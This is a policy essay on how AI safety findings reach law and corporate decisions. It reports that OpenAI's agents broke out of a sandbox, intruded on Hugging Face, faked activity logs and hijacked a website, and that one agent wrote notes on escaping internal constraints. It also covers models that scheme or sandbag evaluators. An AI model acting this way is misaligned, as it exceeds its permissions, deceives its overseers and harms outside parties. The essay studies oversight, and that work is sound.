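SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must:

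- publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, including the results and the role of outside evaluators
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months
- report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury
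- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their framework

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

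The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut it from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In the hypothetical release decision described earlier, a delay cost $200 million, or 200 times the maximum fine. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to change a release decision, so the law has to work mainly by informing the public and officials.

According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), lobbying by the technology industry also weakened the bill. An earlier draft, described in another California Assembly analysis, would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law requires none. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees the law protects. One change made the law stricter by lowering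 the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 people to 50.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the July intrusion

SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

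| What a developer must report | What is known about July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone tampers with, steals or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | No reported theft or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No sign of damage on that scale |
| Loss of control over a model causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
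| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Agents faked some of their activity logs, but during a hacking test |

The last kind comes closest. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording leaves some room for argument, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking rather than deception of its own staff.

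The other three kinds all require actual harm. The Assembly's analysis shows that late amendments added this condition to some of them. As a result, developers do not have to disclose most near misses. This fits badly with the expert report, which had accepted prediction as evidence.

OpenAI may have told the state about the July events in its regular summary of internal risks. Outsiders can't check, because the law exempts those summaries from public records requests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53.

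Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. This is plausible, because the bill counted a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested as an incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the vetoed bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. But reporting the attack would not have prevented it, and an annual audit might not have covered an internal test. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thought regulation belonged at the federal level.

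### Attorneys general and OpenAI's change of position

On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to Sam Altman. They listed earlier warning signs, including notes in which an agent explained how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. They asked the company to preserve its records, including any complaints or recommendations about safeguards for testing, and demanded that it protect employees who reported problems. Those records could show what executives knew, which the outside investigators had agreed not to examine.

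They also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models' most advanced hacking abilities until it could show that it was doing so responsibly. The request was understandable, but OpenAI uses such tests to find out whether a model has become dangerous, so a long halt could have cut off a source of warnings. The letter threatened legal action but was not a court order. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a separate investigation.

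The intrusion caused these responses, and the letter relies on press reports and company statements instead of alignment research. The intrusion also changed OpenAI's public position. The company had fought SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. On 21 August, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

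OpenAI's proposal was narrow. It would require developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not the agents' earlier break-ins within OpenAI's own systems, which could have served as a warning.

In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could give established developers a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI had made a similar point a year earlier, when it was asking for fewer state rules. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary. A rule can be necessary and still favor established developers, so OpenAI's commercial interest alone does not show that the proposal is bad.

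OpenAI made the request when California's legislative session was almost over. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the state's unfinished tasks. It also credited SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Several of its writers had worked on the California expert report, so they were partly judging their own idea.

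### Congress and the White House

The intrusion gave the sponsors of federal legislation a vivid argument for their bill, but it can't have caused the bill, because a draft already existed. In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, ArcaMax reported. They introduced its section on the most advanced models as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, describes seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress.

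The FRONTIER Act uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set heavier duties for larger developers, including independent audits. Developers would report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Trahan urged Congress to act "before the next major incident".

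Congress had passed no such law by the autumn. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing party leaders to hold a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

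*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
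| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, plus possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, but the June draft would have overridden them for three years. The summer's incidents probably contributed to that change, and the November elections may have too, since Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January. The revised FRONTIER Act is stricter and may be harder to pass, because Obernolte has not formally joined it. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if it became law in January 2027.

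The White House has moved faster. President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models days before the June draft. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force gave developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

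The June order came about two months after Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview could attack major software. The disclosure may have prompted the order, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. If so, the government acted on a test result before anyone had suffered a comparable attack.

Executive action is easy to reverse. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has also tried to discourage states from regulating AI. State laws would, however, stay in force if a later president dropped the federal reviews.

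### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms to the public or the economy. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio led one of their working groups.

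Alignment research shaped specific parts of the code. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model and try to prevent models from deceiving evaluators, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test. The code also mentions transparent chains of thought as an emerging safeguard. Officials would have been unlikely to think of such details without the research. The research did not cause the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, before most of these findings existed.

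Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act still binds companies that don't sign, and lets the Commission fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, which could affect a release decision, unlike California's $1 million fine. But the Commission has had this power only since 2 August 2026, so any record of enforcement is at most four months old, too short to show whether the threat of a fine changes what developers do.

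The public also learns less under the European system. Senator Scott Wiener points out that under the AI Act, companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 makes them publish redacted versions.

Britain's AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation because it has no legal power to demand a model, delay a release or make a company publish a result. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues described the British approach as "non-statutory", though they thought draft legislation might be only months away. Voluntary access can be fast because neither side needs lawyers, but a developer that expects an embarrassing result can refuse access.

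The institute also provides the secretariat for the report by Bengio and colleagues, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it mostly influences how governments think about AI safety, which makes its influence hard to trace.

### The Paris Call and the UN request

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

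The phrase "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide when outside testing is needed, much like the loose wording Stelling and colleagues found in company safety frameworks. The shared alerts could be more valuable if companies use them to report near misses as well as actual harm, but a signatory that reports nothing faces no stated penalty.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The request is not binding, and the deadline is ambitious. Governments took two years to sign the Montreal Protocol after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone loss, even though they had a precise chemical mechanism to work from and a short list of products to restrict.

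### Response to research and response to incidents

| What came first | What followed | Time | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 | SB 53 took effect | 23 months | Yes |
| California's expert report, 17 June 2025 | Newsom signed SB 53 | 104 days | Yes |
| OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, 21 July 2026 | Letter from 15 attorneys general | 13 days | No |
| The same disclosure | California's legislative hearing | 20 days | No |
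| The same disclosure | Three federal proposals to let the government block models | About four and a half months | Not yet |

Incidents get officials' attention within days, but most of the quick responses in the table were letters and hearings, which an official can arrange without persuading a majority. The only binding law in the table, SB 53, took longer. Experts first summarised many findings in a report, and a legislator already had a bill that could include their recommendations. The law cites the report but no individual alignment paper.

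Legislators seem to find it much easier to act on findings when a bill is already under discussion. DellaVigna and colleagues found a similar pattern in US cities, which used test results mainly when the tested letter was one they already sent. The intrusion could strengthen the FRONTIER Act within months because Obernolte and Trahan had spent the spring writing it. The comparison involves very few cases, however, and officials may still pass a law in response to the incident in 2027.

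### The case for restraint

A government that regulates AI now has to guess how large the harm will be, which remedy will work, and what the technology will look like when the rule takes effect. Legislators drafting SB 53 could draw on a leading group of experts, but the law's reporting rules still didn't cover the first widely known attack by an AI developer's own models. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that there was "no solid evidence" behind the computing thresholds in American and European policy, but legislators have kept using such thresholds.

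A mistaken rule can hold back a useful model, and that harm is as easy to overlook as the harm from delaying a medicine. A government can also do direct harm, as the United States did with its swine flu vaccination campaign in 1976.

Uncertainty also increases the risk of *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape rules to their own advantage. When nobody outside the industry understands the technology well, officials must rely on the companies they regulate for advice. Large developers can then weaken the requirements they dislike and support those that burden smaller competitors. A government that waits for independent evidence may write a better rule and depend less on the companies.

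The evidence on capture is mixed. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations supplied significantly more research and legal sources. This counts against the idea that companies dominate by submitting large amounts of technical evidence in public comments. However, these comments provide little evidence about private lobbying, where companies probably have more influence.

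Supporters of restraint can also point out that authorities already had legal tools when the July intrusion happened. The attorneys general cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and breaking into computers was already a crime. OpenAI stopped the test and paused training, at considerable cost, without a new law requiring it.

These arguments are strong against a licensing system, which could keep a useful model off the market on thin evidence. They are much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which is a small burden and produces the evidence that supporters of restraint want to wait for. Existing laws also help only if somebody outside the company finds out about an incident. Hugging Face noticed the July attack itself, but Mission Local describes another case in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May and the public learned of it months later from a Reuters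 report.

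## Mechanisms that could make findings bind decisions

Most of the warnings before the July intrusion stayed inside OpenAI, and those that reached executives didn't oblige them to act. Other industries have faced the same problems for decades and tried various remedies. Each remedy addresses a different step between noticing a finding and making the resulting change last, so it can work well at that step without changing the decision.

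### Auditors that the company doesn't choose

Gujarat, a state in western India, required plants with a high potential to pollute to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the customer. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. At the others, the researchers and the state regulator made four changes:

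- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians went back to some plants to check the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut theirs.

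Because the changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment achieved alone. Honest auditing helps people notice a problem and believe it, but the plants cleaned up because a regulator could punish them for what the auditors found, even by closing them. In a related experiment, the same team doubled the inspection rate in Gujarat, and compliance improved only slightly. The extra inspectors visited plants at random and found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's staff did when choosing where to go.

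AI developers generally choose their own outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, a company owned by the consultancy Accenture, as the first to work inside its offices. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) links to an earlier report that Anthropic is paying Faculty and has said that such reviews should not work this way. METR depends less on the companies it examines, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it worked at OpenAI's invitation in July and August, and used roughly $400,000 of computing at OpenAI's expense.

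Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards against this dependence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between jobs at auditors and AI companies. Standard terms would stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

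A levy on the largest developers could fund a pool like Gujarat's. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can do the audits and developers want to bar auditors from working for two of them at once. If there were four developers and four qualified auditors, such a ban would leave little room to rotate the auditors.

### What an AI auditor needs to see

Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the July intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks arise while only staff are using a model, and many depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. A finished model may also detect that it is being tested.

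*Embedded assessors* work inside the company they assess, with roughly an employee's access. Nuclear regulators, bank examiners and meat inspectors already work this way. In AI, METR ran the first trial in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. According to METR, the assessors found previously unknown vulnerabilities in both exercises, which is the best evidence so far that embedded assessors notice things that staff miss.

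*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. Assessors would examine how a company monitors its agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. They would see whatever staff doing the same job can see, and the company would have to give a specific reason for refusing access to anything else. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

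The plan also covers how the company handles a finding, which many auditing proposals neglect. One senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and the company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt, then report on its progress. These steps would help findings reach someone with authority and make it harder for the company to quietly drop a promised fix. However, the company could still publicly reject the recommendations and continue as before.

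Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception. The paper says the best current audits reach the lowest level, and it calls for the leading developers to reach the next one soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels.

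An auditor doesn't always need more access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small programs to act as auditors. They varied each program's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's internals it could see.

| Task | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Measure whether a model treats two groups differently | More queries and a larger program |
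| Catch a developer that substitutes a false answer for the model's real one | Access to the model's internals |
| Detect lies by four language models | Access to one internal layer; deeper access added little |

A developer that refuses to expose its model's internals could therefore sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead. But these were controlled simulations of model access. An auditor investigating the July intrusion would also have needed alert logs and staff interviews, which more queries could not replace.

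### The dispute over what reviewers may publish

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies privately sought significant control over publication. According to Stan, these people said that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

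Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work, because evaluators it knows decide what to publish. It said it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators until they have learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

The companies' worry about trade secrets is reasonable, because an evaluator who sees how a model was trained could take that knowledge to a competitor. But as another of Reuters' sources pointed out, the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an outsider needs to judge the risk. For example, a training method that rewards break-ins is a trade secret and also a safety finding.

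On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the thezvi blog. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

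The rule on interviews is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose three engineers tell Apollo that a manager saw signs of sabotage in training and let the run continue, but no document records it. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and that this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects people from false accusations, but it also restricts evidence of what staff knew and when, which is the kind that was missing after July.

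Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than an audit, because it is mainly meant for OpenAI's own researchers.

Outside reviewers can get better terms. For METR's May report on risks at four developers, each company approved which non-public evidence could appear but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, it read the full text and publicly assessed whether the redactions were justified.

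Reading the private version can matter a great deal. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the overall speedup had passed two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left readers far more confident than Anthropic was that the speedup was still below two.

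Laws may soon set some of these terms. From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations of catastrophic risk every four months. The Illinois audits will check whether a company complies with the law, so a company whose safety framework contains few commitments could pass an honest audit.

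### Safety cases and what reviewers do with them

Offshore oil operators in Britain have had to submit safety cases since 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It mainly makes worrying results harder to disbelieve, because a manager can't dismiss one without explaining why the argument still holds. It also puts the burden of proof on the company.

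In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company. The case concerned *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The company argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

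Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praise the case's clarity and the decision to publish it, but find gaps in both of its parts.

On the first part of the argument, the reviewers looked for severe harm that had not required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a bad software change. Neither case involved deception; somebody had access to an important system, and the usual checks failed. Both were accidents, and the Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike example still weakens the argument,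 because a misaligned model could make one destructive change without having to hide for long.

On the second part, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the abilities in real use. The case also didn't prove that the model had performed as well as it could.

The review suggested that Google DeepMind define "severe harm", say which teams would use the model and with what permissions, test the model in more realistic conditions, state what evidence would invalidate the safety case, and examine its own procedures as well as the model. But Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the safety case had influenced the release of Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise. If it was research, they held it to a stricter standard than it was written to meet. Their contact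 with the company was limited to a clarification at the start and comments on a draft, so they spent time reconstructing information they could otherwise have asked for.

Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. In the official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and nobody with authority had challenged them. No experiment shows that safety cases reduce accidents, and offshore platforms changed in many other ways after 1992.

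### Authority to stop

An executive can receive a clear warning through any of these mechanisms and still set it aside. To prevent that, someone who doesn't answer to the executive needs the power to block the decision.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on a release. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group of trustees, chooses most of the board but can't veto a model directly. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies review the evidence. Meta's 2025 framework gives the decision to a leadership team.

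OpenAI has the strongest formal arrangement. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a safety committee of its nonprofit's board could halt a release, even one that the company's thresholds allowed. There appears to be no public case of such a body blocking a release that the chief executive wanted. That may mean the executives have been careful, or that the committees rarely disagree with them. Control over releases also wouldn't have stopped the July tests, because OpenAI hadn't released the main model involved.

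Licensing gives outsiders the power to block a product. A drug company in the United States can't sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, and Frances Kelsey used an early form of this power to hold up thalidomide. The best evidence that licensing changes what companies sell comes from drugs approved before the rules were tightened. In 1962, Congress began to require proof that drugs work, and the FDA then reviewed products it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984, it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, nearly a third. Their makers had sold them for years without withdrawing them voluntarily. These figures measure effectiveness, however, and are little help in estimating how many dangerous products licensing keeps off the market.

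Aircraft certification shows how licensing can weaken. An airline can't fly a new design until the FAA certifies it, but the agency lets authorised employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking, as Boeing staff did for the 737 MAX. The FAA didn't have enough experts to do all the work itself, and a new AI regulator would have the same problem, probably worse.

In Congress, the MONITOR Act would require approval before a model is released, and the Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt a model, according to a news report on Representative Lieu's website. Requiring approval delays every advanced model, including harmless ones. The power to halt a model imposes no burden until officials use it, but to use it they need to know about the danger and prove it quickly.

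### Reporting near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

The United States created a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and issues alerts. The FAA can punish pilots but doesn't run the system. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless there was a crime or an accident. This gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed, and the alerts warn other companies about them.

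The National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious accidents and can demand documents and testimony, but it can't order anybody to change anything. The FAA must answer its recommendations within 90 days and may refuse them. Regulators and companies have adopted roughly four out of five of the board's recommendations, though sometimes slowly. In 1996, after a fuel tank exploded on a TWA flight and killed 230 people, the board asked for tanks that were less likely to explode. The FAA issued a rule requiring them in 2008.

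Airline travel has become much safer since the 1970s, but engines, training and air traffic control improved at the same time, so nobody can isolate what the reports and investigations contributed.

AI has nothing comparable. California's SB 53 leaves out most near misses, and OpenAI set the terms for the only outside investigation of the July intrusion. Goyal and colleagues report that the three investigators could answer seven agreed questions and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information. Greenblatt and the two METR investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. The narrow questions therefore limited the investigation more than the redactions did. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted what the investigators could see.

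On 28 July, METR proposed a fuller kind of investigation, which The Decoder summarises. Companies would log every incident in which an agent acts against its users' or developers' intentions, and study the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these studies or at least review them. They would try to answer two sets of questions:

- **What the model did.** Which safeguards were running? How did its reasoning develop? Did it deceive people or work with other copies of itself, and would it have gone further in slightly different circumstances?
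- **Why it did so.** Did particular training runs reward this behaviour? Did it appear suddenly, and would the developer's planned fix remove the cause?

The investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar events. For the deepest studies, they would also want the developer to retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that all this could take weeks or months, and suggests a quick, narrow inquiry first to establish the basic facts.

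If OpenAI had investigated why its agents broke in at the start of July, instead of only patching the hole, it might have found in its training records that they had been rewarded for breaking out. But METR's plan depends on companies agreeing to it. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams noted that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident, and called for a federal body that can compel documents and testimony.

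### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

Employees can report problems that a company would leave out of an incident log. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them. Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

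Money seems to encourage people to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, somebody who exposes a fraud against the US government can receive between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. This matters most in healthcare, because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. But the size of the gap suggests that protection against being fired isn't enough by itself to get employees to speak up.

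SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at large AI developers when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. They must reasonably believe that the company's conduct creates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The company must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who reports through it a monthly update on its response.

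These protections might not have covered someone who reported the agents' message board in May, because an employee who had only seen some strange messages could hardly have shown a danger on the scale that the law calls catastrophic. The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would go further and protect reports of a substantial danger to the public even if nobody had broken a law. It would also stop companies from using contracts to take that right away.

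Neither offers a reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, but only for violations of securities law. An employee might qualify by showing that an AI company had misled investors about safety, but not by showing only that it had ignored a good warning.

Whistleblowing lets people who know about a problem reach somebody with authority when the usual channels fail. Rewards for whistleblowers can also attract false or exaggerated reports, and an agency without technical staff may not know which ones to pursue.

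### Making developers pay for the harm

In the hypothetical release decision described earlier, the developer would have delayed its flagged model if it had borne a larger share of the possible $20 billion loss. Liability law can raise that share, which gives the person deciding more reason to act on the same evidence.

Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a developer worth $5 billion can pay at most a quarter of a $20 billion loss. Compulsory insurance is meant to solve this. If an insurer had to cover the whole loss and could see the safety test, a fair premium would be about $590 million for a flagged model and $100 million for one that passed. Fixing the flagged model for $200 million would then clearly be worthwhile. But if the insurer couldn't see the test, it would have to charge every model the average, about $200 million. The developer would pay the same premium whether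 or not it fixed the fault, so the premium would give it no reason to act on the warning.

Insurance depends on honest audits, and the American nuclear industry combines the two. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators founded an institute that inspects and rates every plant. Its ratings affect how much the operators pay for some of their insurance.

Workers' compensation provides the best statistical evidence that insurance can make companies safer. American employers buy insurance against injuries to their staff, and large companies with more injuries pay higher premiums. In 1989, Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that without the system, deaths at work in the industries they studied would rise by more than 20%. They based the estimate on comparisons between jobs and states, not an experiment. Workplace deaths are also common enough for insurers to calculate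 the odds, whereas nobody has data on AI models helping to cause epidemics.

Insurers may refuse to provide cover. In 1976, they would not cover the makers of the swine flu vaccine, so the US government had to take on the risk. Brundage and colleagues, who report that insurers have been asking for permission to exclude AI from their policies, want governments to settle those requests quickly and to require the AI companies they buy from to have explicit cover.

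Liability can also discourage people from looking for problems. A memo that warns of a danger is useful to engineers, but a victim's lawyer can use it against the company, so the company might tell staff not to write such things down. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by treating a documented response to a warning as a partial defence, so that companies with no records would be in the worst position.

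### A duty to list every change

A safety framework can't bind a future decision if the company can rewrite it without anybody noticing, and Zhu found that companies did not clearly announce most of their important changes. SB 53 only partly solves this problem. It requires companies to justify material changes, but a company could comply by explaining the new version in general terms.

A stricter rule would require companies to publish a marked-up comparison and a table listing, for each changed commitment, the old wording, the new wording, whether the company considers the change stronger or weaker, and the reason for it. Under this rule, when Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from one of its thresholds, it would have had to print both versions side by side and explain the removal. Complying would take a few days' work for each revision and reveal no trade secrets, since the documents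 are already public.

The duty mainly helps a change last. Whether it would influence companies is uncertain, because disclosure often has less effect than people expect. Los Angeles began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and a famous study found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues cast doubt on that result. California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California just before the grades appeared, and nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same fall.

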